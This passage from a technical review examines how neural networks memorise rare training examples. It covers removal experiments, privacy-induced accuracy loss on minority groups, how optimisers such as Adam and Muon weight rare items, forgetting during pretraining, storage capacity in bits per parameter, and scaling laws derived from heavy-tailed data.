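Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on text. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, for three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. On all three, removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. That difference is about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences.

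Zheng and Jiang also measured how unusual the memorised reviews were, whereas Feldman and Zhang had judged unusualness by eye. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative review were positive, compared with 36% in the tenth of negative reviews with the highest memorisation scores. These reviews often praised a film's premise before condemning the rest. In the sentence-pair task, one highly memorised example required the model to treat "iPod" and "mp3 player" as equivalent, a pairing that occurred only once in the training data.

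Zheng and Jiang estimated memorisation with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to predict how a model would change if one training example had slightly less weight. This avoids retraining, but Usynin and colleagues point out that deep networks violate the method's assumptions and that its estimates often correlate poorly with the results of leaving examples out. Zheng and Jiang checked their scores on CIFAR-10 and found, as Feldman and Zhang had, that removing the highest-scoring images did more damage than removing random ones. The removal results for text are therefore useful evidence even if the individual scores are rough, but they don't show how often one test sentence depends on one training sentence.

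### When less memorisation improves accuracy

In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that regularisation could make networks worse at fitting random labels, with little effect on their test accuracy when they were trained on true labels. Some took this as evidence that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularised networks still memorised many of the random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show how a network performs without memorising.

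Distillation poses a harder problem for the theory. In this method, a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher" instead of learning from the labels alone. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, found that distillation lowered students' average memorisation scores but raised their test accuracy. Of the CIFAR-100 examples that distillation made a student memorise less, about 97% were ones that larger networks tend to memorise more than smaller networks do, although only 17.5% of all examples are of this type. Many examples of this type were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a photograph labelled "sunflower" that also shows a bee.

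Lukasik and colleagues suggest that not fitting these examples leaves the student more capacity for easier ones. Memorising correct rare labels could still help. But the result weakens Feldman's argument that a learner has to memorise useless examples along with useful ones, because the teacher's probabilities seem to help the student avoid fitting some of the doubtful labels. However, the teacher was trained on the same labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole process could work without memorisation.

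Lukasik and colleagues also found that making a network larger can reduce its average memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the average memorisation score rose with depth up to 20 layers, then fell slightly. Networks with 20 layers already fitted nearly all their training examples, but deeper ones were better at predicting examples left out of training, so they needed to memorise fewer labels.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to suppress memorisation without removing any data. They gave each training image a random label as well as its real one, and trained an extra output layer to predict the random label from the network's representation. This layer can succeed only if the representation contains details that identify particular images. It predicted about 70% of the random labels on ImageNet, even though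 the main network had trained only on the real ones. Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed the main network to make this prediction impossible.

The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but even a weak penalty lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how thoroughly each dataset covers its classes. When they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, although the networks memorised more. When they added wrong labels to the full dataset, the penalty helped a great deal. Near-duplicates explain part of the harm on CIFAR-100, since the penalty did less damage on a version with the duplicated test images replaced. The penalty also did not improve the language model RoBERTa's accuracy on topic classification.

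The ImageNet gain doesn't necessarily contradict the long tail theory. Feldman's theorem compares a model with the best possible learner, and a network with 67% accuracy is far from that. A penalty could improve such a network's general features enough to outweigh the loss on rare examples. The network also still memorised. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last of twelve layers, random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Applying it to all twelve reduced memorisation throughout the network but didn't improve test accuracy.

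On CIFAR-100, an image's Feldman score had almost no correlation (0.08) with how easy it was to predict the image's random label. Becker and colleagues argue that the score really measures whether a network can generalise to an image from the rest of the data. This is the relevant quantity for the long tail theory, though, because a network gains nothing by memorising a label it could have predicted anyway.

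Memorisation can also make a network worse when it has learned the wrong rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network may fit most examples through a misleading correlation and memorise the exceptions, which leaves no training error to push it towards a better rule.

### Who loses when memorisation is limited?

Feldman and Zhang predicted that techniques that limit memorisation would harm under-represented groups most, and cited differential privacy as a case where this had already happened. At each step of gradient descent, the usual method for differentially private training shrinks any example's gradient (its contribution to the parameter update) that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total.

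In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested this on MNIST after cutting the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. The table compares the rare 8 with the digit 2, which remained common.

| Training method | Accuracy on 8 (rare) | Accuracy on 2 (common) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Differentially private | 77% | 98% |

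A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a size of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Limiting every gradient to a size of 1 removed most of this advantage, and the added noise then obscured much of what remained. When gradients were limited but no noise was added, accuracy on 8s was still 93%.

The same pattern appeared in more realistic tasks. When trained privately, a gender classifier lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its training examples, than on lighter-skinned faces, which made up 29,500. A sentiment classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English lost more accuracy on the smaller group. In a task with eight broad classes of plants and animals, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on large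 classes but did much worse on small ones. Reptiles were an exception, a fairly small class on which both models did well.

Average accuracy can hide these losses. The private and ordinary models both predicted the next word in Reddit posts with about 18% accuracy, but the private model used a smaller vocabulary and did worse for people who used between 500 and 1,000 different words. Common words account for most correct predictions, so losing the rarer ones barely changed the average.

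These results support the practical prediction better than they support the theory behind it. A network can learn to recognise an 8 from 500 examples without depending on any particular one, so the drop to 77% isn't mainly a failure to memorise singletons. The formal privacy guarantee in the MNIST experiment was also too loose to rule out memorisation. It allowed one example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 500, which permits memorisation scores above 0.99. Accuracy fell because gradient limits and noise weaken the signal from any small group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in today's large language models.

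Feldman and Zhang expected similar effects from model compression, which includes pruning (deleting parameters) and quantisation (storing them with less precision). Lukasik and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression lowered accuracy on tail classes, and other work in which distillation lowered it on some hard examples. A distilled model can therefore be better on average but worse on some rare cases.

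Becker and colleagues tested their penalty on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very few training images in some classes. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Results for larger classes were mixed. The penalty was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full ImageNet. It may have suppressed the learning of general features as well as the memorisation of labels, since a network should be able to learn some general features of a class from 79 images.

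## Why does training fit frequent items first?

A large network can eventually fit both common and rare training examples, but it usually fits the common ones much sooner. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, which weights each item's loss by how often the item appears. The gradient has the same weights, so if a model is equally wrong about two items and one appears a thousand times less often, the rarer item contributes a thousand times less to each update.

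### Two items, one a thousand times rarer

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) explains the consequences with a toy problem, which we can reduce to two items. One appears 1,000 times in the dataset and the other once. Each has its own parameter, which starts at 1 and should be 0, and the loss on each item is half the square of its parameter. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the common item's parameter by about 0.001 and the rare item's by about 0.999. The common item's parameter falls to about 0.001 in one step, while the rare item's takes about 690 steps to halve and about 6,900 to reach 0.001.

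Larger steps don't solve this, because with a step size above about 2, the common item's parameter overshoots zero by more than its starting distance and moves further from zero with every step. The most common item therefore limits the step size for all the others.

With only two items, the delay would hardly affect the average loss, because fitting the common item removes 99.9% of that loss. In heavy-tailed data, the rare items together account for much of the loss. Suppose one item makes up half the data and 1,000 equally rare items make up the rest. With a step size of 2, gradient descent fits the common item in one step. Half of the average loss then remains, and halving that remainder takes nearly 350 more steps.

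Other optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes, are less sensitive to frequency. Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. With steps of 0.01, both parameters in the two-item example reach zero after 100 steps. Adam, for years the standard optimiser for language models, works similarly. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If an item's gradients are a thousand times smaller, both numbers shrink by the same factor and the step stays the same.

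### Gradient descent and Adam on rare classes

Kunstner and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. They divided its tokens (the words and word fragments it predicts) by frequency into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

The same thing happened with images once the classes were unbalanced. On the original MNIST digits, both optimisers reduced the training loss to zero. Kunstner and colleagues then added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and adding a small barcode in one corner. The new classes made up half the data, and gradient descent made almost no progress on them.

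The simplest case was a linear softmax model, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the input's numbers and converts the scores into probabilities. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, with no relation to the labels, so no class was inherently harder than another. The model could nevertheless fit every label because each input contained enough numbers. Gradient descent still fitted the rare classes more slowly than Adam did.

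In these experiments, the gap remained when every update used the whole dataset, so it doesn't arise only because small batches often leave out the rare classes. Rescaling the whole gradient without changing its direction helped less than sign descent, which changes it, so the gradient's overall size doesn't fully explain the gap either. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved gradient descent's results.

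However, the gap disappears when all the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that an update for one barely affects the model's output for any other. A class with a thousand examples is then a thousand separate fitting problems, each with the same small weight as a singleton. Frequent classes are fitted first only when their examples are similar enough to push the parameters in the same direction. The random inputs above weren't orthogonal, because all their numbers were positive. Any two had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction.

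In the opposite case, where all examples of a class are identical, Kunstner and colleagues prove that under gradient descent the loss on a class of frequency π falls as 1/(πt), where t is the training time. A class a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times longer to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially and at the same rate for every class. They note that this setting favours sign descent because each class's input acts on a separate set of parameters.

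The loss on rare classes can even rise at first. A model that starts by giving every token the same probability soon raises the probability of common tokens, which lowers the probability of the rest. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, tracked the rarest 5% of tokens while training another small GPT-2. The loss on these tokens rose throughout the experiment with plain gradient descent, but rose sharply and then fell with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

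Lezane and colleagues found a similar difference for a subpopulation hidden inside a larger class. They trained models to separate one type of forest from all other types, with equal numbers of examples in each class. Aspen forest made up 1.6% of the data. Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 64% with AdamW and 51% with gradient descent, while accuracy on the majority was 91% and 88%, respectively.

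Kunstner and colleagues mainly studied training loss, and fitting rare examples sooner doesn't guarantee better answers on new ones. But their language model's loss on held-out text showed the same pattern. They don't claim that imbalance is the only reason Adam does better.

### What Muon changes

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices of parameters instead of single entries. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each linking one direction in a layer's input to one direction in its output, with a strength called its singular value. Muon takes a running sum of recent gradients and sets the singular values of all its components to approximately 1, without changing the directions they link.

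*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact as a link, stored in a matrix, from a subject and relation, such as "The United Nations headquarters is located in", to an answer, such as "New York City". If different facts use orthogonal directions, the gradient has roughly one component per fact, and early in training each component's singular value reflects how often that fact appears. Setting all the singular values to 1 removes the effect of frequency, so the update no longer favours common facts over rare ones.

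Adam can't always do this, because it rescales each entry separately and a fact may be spread over many entries. Suppose that, in a matrix of four entries, learning a common fact requires the change (½, ½, ½, ½) and learning a rare fact requires (½, −½, −½, ½). If the update combines them in a ratio of 999 to 1, its entries are 0.500, 0.499, 0.499 and 0.500. Keeping only the signs gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which contains none of the rare fact's pattern. Muon adds the two patterns at equal strength, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified Muon learns all facts almost equally well whatever directions they use, whereas a simplified Adam does so only for some choices of directions.

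To find out which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon, they trained a 160-million-parameter language model, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. In the attention layers, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps.

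| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss | Share of Muon's full gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All attention and feed-forward | 3.565 | 100% |

The value, output and feed-forward matrices account for nearly all the gain. Earlier research had identified them as the main places where transformers store associations. The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

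Wang and colleagues then tested recall directly, using invented biographies of more than 200,000 people whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. All the optimisers quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rarest, gradient descent did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned faster and more evenly than Adam. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices kept most of the improvement on rare people, while using it only for the query and key matrices gave little improvement.

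*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of several later papers that examine this advantage. It derives how the loss falls with training time in a simplified model of stored facts. Without noise, gradient descent gives the same 1/(πt) result that Kunstner and colleagues found, while a simplified Muon reduces the loss on every fact at the same exponential rate. The paper also analyses data with some wrong answers and groups of facts whose frequencies follow a power law. If the exponent is 1.5, its formulas imply that ten times as much training cuts the reducible loss about a hundredfold with Muon, but at best roughly halves it with gradient descent. These results assume orthogonal directions and leave out Muon's running sum of gradients.

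*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the loss falls in a single step. Curvature makes this fall smaller than the initial slope predicts, because the slope changes during the step. In a 124-million-parameter model, Adam and Muon had similar slopes and step lengths, but curvature along Adam's steps was 1.76 times as high on average. On synthetic text, the difference grew as the data became more imbalanced.

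Muon's advantage may mostly be speed. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025, *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*) ran experiments on image datasets where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones, and found that Muon's lead on rare classes was largest early in training. They also prove that, in a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent and a simplified Muon eventually reach the same solution. Gradient descent learns common classes faster, while the simplified Muon learns every class at the same rate until that class is fully learned. Stopping early therefore hurts gradient descent more on rare classes. Lezane and colleagues found that whether Muon or Adam did better depended on the problem.

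### Forgetting between exposures

A rare fact is missing from almost every batch of text used to train a language model. When it is missing, it contributes no gradient for an optimiser to amplify, and updates for other text can undo what the model has learned about it.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this in the open model OLMo. They continued training partly trained versions of the model and inserted passages of invented facts about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. Throughout training, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct phrase at the end of test sentences.

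Each exposure raised the logarithm of this probability, and the gain then faded. In the 7-billion-parameter version, every tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removed between 14 and 26 percentage points of the gain. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, but the gains from copies tended to fade faster, and the two ended up at a similar level.

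Extending these trends, Chang and colleagues estimate that the gain would disappear after between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. They propose that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are further apart than this "learnability threshold", however long it trains, because it loses each gain before the next exposure. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, the estimates correspond to between 2 and 30 evenly spaced appearances. They are rough, because the measurements covered fewer than 7 billion tokens after the last exposure, and forgetting may slow down or speed up beyond that. Chang and colleagues also expect the threshold to differ between kinds of facts.

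The threshold depends on how the model is trained. With batches a sixteenth of the usual size, the model gained more from each exposure, but it was estimated to forget that gain completely within dozens of times fewer tokens. The larger model gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion parameters. But versions that had already trained on more text didn't gain more per exposure, which suggests that longer training improves factual knowledge mainly by providing more exposures.

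A model may retain nothing from a fact it sees very early in training. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small transformers on invented biographies and found three stages of learning. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible using these statistics alone, without information about any individual. They learned facts about particular people only in the third stage.

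During the flat stage, the models were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a fact about them. Until they could do this, the training signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace was spread over irrelevant words. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the flat stage disappeared. The flat stage also ended sooner when some people appeared much more often than others, but the models then learned facts about the rarest people more slowly.

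Zucchet and colleagues also showed that forgetting comes from learning new material. When they continued training a model on new people only, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. When they continued training on just some of the original people, accuracy did not collapse. Attention patterns hardly changed while the model forgot, and a small feed-forward network without attention forgot in much the same way. The new facts were therefore probably overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers.

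### Exposure count or share of the data?

Suppose we triple a dataset by adding text that never mentions a certain fact. In one pass through the data, the model still sees the fact as many times as before, but the fact's share of the data drops to a third of what it was. Will the model learn it less well?

Under the 1/(πt) formula, tripling the dataset makes no difference, because frequency multiplied by training time is proportional to the number of exposures, which stays the same. The flat stage in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments also suggests that the number of exposures is what matters. When all the people were equally common, the length of this stage was nearly proportional to the number of people. With ten times as many people, each person appeared a tenth as often, but the stage still ended after about the same number of exposures per person.

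In long training runs, forgetting makes a fact's share of the training data matter too. Suppose the gains from separate exposures add up, and each fades to nothing over 100 billion tokens. If a fact appears once every 10 billion tokens, only the last ten exposures still contribute at any given time. Training for longer would then just replace faded gains with new ones, so the model would learn the fact better only if it appeared more often. In a run much shorter than 100 billion tokens, most of each gain may survive, so the number of exposures better predicts how well the model learns the fact. If Chang and colleagues' estimates are right, runs of several trillion tokens are long enough for the share to matter for many facts. But this is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the number of exposures and the share independently.

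Experiments in 2025 found that planting a fixed number of documents in the training data can teach a language model a distinctive pattern, regardless of the dataset's size. This suggests that the number of exposures matters more than their share of the data, but such a pattern may be unusually hard to overwrite because little else in the data resembles it. Updates for thousands of other birthdays can overwrite what the model has learned about one person's birthday, and all of these birthdays must fit within the model's limited capacity.

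## How much of the tail can a model of a given size hold?

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and each can store only a limited amount of information, so the model's total capacity is limited too. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. Recording a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so storing a birth city drawn at random from 200 cities takes about 7.6 bits.

### Bits per parameter

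Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, worth about 47.6 bits in total. The values were random, so a model could not infer one from another and had to store them all. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the stored bits by measuring how uncertain the trained model still was about the values. If it gave the correct city a probability of one half, it was missing one of the city's 7.6 bits and had stored the other 6.6. They also counted the information needed to specify which names were in the data.

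When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the facts about roughly 3.8 million of these people after 1,000 appearances, or 1.9 million after 100. Most of this knowledge was usable, because after extra training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half.

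*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 704 bits. A string that a model has memorised can be compressed into fewer bits using that model, and the bits saved measure how much the model has stored. As the dataset grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

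| Data | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Invented biographies | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 4 bits each | 0.7 |
| Random strings | 16-bit training | 3.5 |
| Random strings | 32-bit training | 3.8 |

The two sets of figures differ partly because of the amount of training. One of Morris and colleagues' models has 7 million parameters. A dataset just large enough to fill it has about 36,000 strings, and each would appear about 57,000 times during training. The two groups also counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token in their random strings. A model trained on biographies has to use some of its parameters to learn how sentences express a birth date or an employer, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not include this in their count.

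Doubling the number of bits in each parameter raised Morris and colleagues' capacity figure by only 9%, so most of the added bits stored nothing. All these figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might fit more into the same parameters.

The constant also varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter. But in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model twice as large can store about twice as much of the same kind of data.

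### When there is more text than space

Real text, unlike random strings, is partly predictable. Morris and colleagues therefore separated the information a model stores about particular passages from what it has learned about language in general. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model compressed it better than a reference model did, usually a larger one trained on much more text.

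Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with duplicate passages removed. When a dataset was small enough to fit, models stored its passages individually. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room for separate passages must instead store patterns that many passages share. When the dataset was large enough, the models could complete training passages no more often than new ones.

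Today's language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter can store about 0.002 bits per token. A model this small relative to its data can't memorise every singleton, however much that would improve its accuracy, so training has to favour some items over others.

### Thresholds in mixed data

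In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how a model divides its capacity between facts and ordinary text. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into educational web pages and trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. When biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, the model learned almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy rose steadily. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies went from near-zero accuracy at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. With the share fixed, accuracy stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then climbed quickly past 60%.

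More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. The model had enough capacity for the biographies, which come to 16 million bits at roughly 50 bits each. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, its 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million bits.

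This experiment also separates a fact's number of exposures from its share of the data. Above a 40% share, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the share, so the number of exposures needed stayed constant. At lower shares, that number rose steeply, and below the threshold even thousands of exposures were too few.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing how much an extra bit of storage lowers the average loss when it is used for a fact and when it is used for web text. If a fact is relevant to one prediction in a million, each bit stored about it lowers the loss by a millionth of a bit until the model has stored the whole fact. For web text, each extra bit lowers the loss by less as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. If the loss on web text is C + A × M^(−α), where M is the capacity already used for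 it and C and A are constants, one more bit lowers that loss by αA × M^(−α−1).

The best use of a small model's capacity is therefore to spend all of it on web text. As capacity increases, the value of another bit spent on web text eventually drops to the value of a bit spent on the facts. From there, all additional capacity should go to the facts until the model has stored every one. If the facts are equally common, they all become worth storing at the same size, which produces the sudden jump. Setting the two values equal shows that a fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the whole mixture exceeds a threshold:

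f ∝ M^(−(1+α))

To test this formula, Gu and colleagues gave 100 groups of biographies different frequencies and recorded the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80% in models of different sizes. They measured an exponent of 1.152, compared with the 1.283 implied by the loss on web text. They also examined existing Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often facts appear in training text. In each family, larger models answered reliably about less popular subjects than smaller models did, although the exponent varied between families.

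The theory predicts, and Gu and colleagues confirmed, that discarding some of the biographies can increase the number a model learns, because the rest then appear more often. In one mixture, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of them and left the biographies' total share of the mixture unchanged, accuracy rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

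The derivation assumes that training finds the best possible allocation and that the facts have nothing in common with the web text. Gu and colleagues also expect blurrier transitions in real sources such as Wikipedia, because these mix facts of different difficulty and frequency. In such sources, the threshold applies to each fact separately.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a related effect that more training mostly removes. They trained models on a set of useful biographies but filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people, too many for the models to learn. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models had stored a twentieth as much about this set as models trained without junk. After 1,000 exposures, they had stored about 77% as much as models that had 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeatedly described just 1,000 people did no harm.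 The more varied junk probably slowed learning more than it competed for space, since, unlike web pages, it contained few patterns worth storing.

### How a ranked list produces a power law

A language model's average loss falls roughly as a power of its size and of the amount of training data. A heavy tail in the data can explain these "scaling laws" if models learn items in order of frequency.

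Suppose the item of rank k has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), with α above zero, and a model has learned the K most frequent items. Its remaining loss comes from all the others:

Σ k^(−(1+α)) over k > K ≈ K^(−α)/α

If each item takes up a fixed number of parameters, K is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss falls as N^(−α).

If data is the limit instead, suppose a model learns an item after τ exposures. In a dataset of size D, the rarest item it learns is the one whose expected count is τ, so D × K^(−(1+α)) is proportional to τ. K then grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as

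D^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 1, ten times as many parameters cut the loss to a tenth, but ten times as much data cuts it only to about a third.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the data formula for a lookup table that learns each item from one exposure. The table's error is the missing mass, which is the total probability of the items it hasn't seen. Most of this error comes from items with frequencies near 1/n, as does the benefit of memorising singletons in Feldman's theory. Without a heavy tail, the error falls much faster, exponentially if there are finitely many equally common items and as 1/n if frequencies drop exponentially with rank. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning but believes it captures a real cause of scaling laws.

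Michaud, Liu and colleagues extended the argument to parameters and training time in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They proposed that networks learn separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta. To test this, they built a dataset of 500 small tasks with α = 0.4. Each task was to decide whether three specific positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each task quite suddenly, generally starting with the common ones, and the average loss over all the tasks followed a smooth power law.

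Not all the exponents matched the predictions. Loss fell as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because rare tasks took less extra time to learn than their frequencies implied. Michaud and colleagues trained with Adam, which is less sensitive to frequency than plain gradient descent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates this exponent and proposes a variant that accounts for such optimisers.

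The evidence from real text is weaker. In the Pythia family of open language models, loss fell in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.083. Under the theory, this implies that the frequency of the kth most common quantum falls as k^(−1.083). Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 correct predictions by the similarity of their gradients and found that the group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is consistent with the predicted exponent, but also with quite different ones. The loss on most individual tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, so either most predictions depend on many quanta or learning isn't divided into discrete units.

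### Does the tail determine how fast language models improve?

The ranked-list argument treats items as independent, but grammar and meaning connect words. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied artificial data with similar connections. A rule replaces a class label with a short sequence of symbols, further rules replace each of those symbols, and so on down to the visible tokens. They made the frequencies of the rules at one level follow Zipf's law and trained networks on two tasks.

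In the classification task, the networks had to infer the label from the tokens. After a long initial stage whose length depended on the hierarchy, the error fell as D^(−α/(1+α)). This is Hutter's exponent, although the networks were learning rules and could not succeed by memorising whole sequences.

In the other task, predicting the last token from the earlier ones, the Zipf exponent did not determine how fast the loss fell. With more data, the network could detect correlations between more distant tokens and use them to infer higher levels of the hierarchy. In the main experiment, which had 32 symbols at each level and 8 rules per symbol, learning each further level takes about 64 times as much data and cuts the reducible loss to a quarter. The reducible loss therefore falls as D^(−1/3), whether the rules are equally common or differ widely in frequency.

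Rare rules still required more data, and the network could not deduce them from common ones. The rules' frequencies affected the final loss and the details of the loss curve, but not its overall slope. The average loss can therefore improve at the same rate for two datasets even if rare rules are much harder to learn in one of them. The artificial data is simpler than language because every sequence has the same tree structure and context never changes what a rule does.

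The later paper *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) extends this account to real text. It predicts how loss falls as training data increases, using two measurements of the text: how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The predictions, which have no adjustable parameters, closely matched the results of training two types of language model on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

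*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) defends the link between word frequencies and scaling laws. It argues that Zipf's law makes vocabulary grow as a power of text length, that the information in a text then grows in a similar way, and that scaling laws follow. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the paper leaves the values of the exponents to future work. The theory based on correlations therefore has stronger evidence on how more data affects language models, but it doesn't cover the effect of more parameters, where the tail may still matter.

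### What scale does for rare items

Gu and colleagues' threshold is more informative about rare facts than the average loss is. The ranked list leads to the same formula, since a model that can hold N times as many items reaches items that are N^(1+α) times rarer. With the measured exponent of 1.152, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Larger models may also need fewer exposures, since *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that they memorise faster even when the data has no structure to exploit.

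Estimates of the model size needed to hold most recorded facts vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. This requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact and a model that stores little else. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests, mainly because structured knowledge takes up so much of the model's capacity.

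An alternative to enlarging the whole model is to reserve parameters for the tail. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) adds a large bank of parameters to a language model, which uses only a small, relevant part of the bank for each text. Training on text about other subjects mostly updates other parts of the bank, so it is less likely to overwrite a rare fact.

Collecting more data of the same kind gives every fact more exposures but doesn't change its share of the data, so a fact below the threshold may stay unlearned. More data also brings in items that were missing before, which adding parameters can't do, but it does so slowly. By Hutter's formula, if α is 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the missing mass by only 19%.

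## Are frequent and rare items stored in different ways?

Image classifiers mostly memorise the labels of rare, atypical examples, while language models are most likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in their training text. These findings are compatible because Feldman's score measures how much a model depends on one copy of an example, whereas verbatim memorisation depends on how firmly the model has stored the text.

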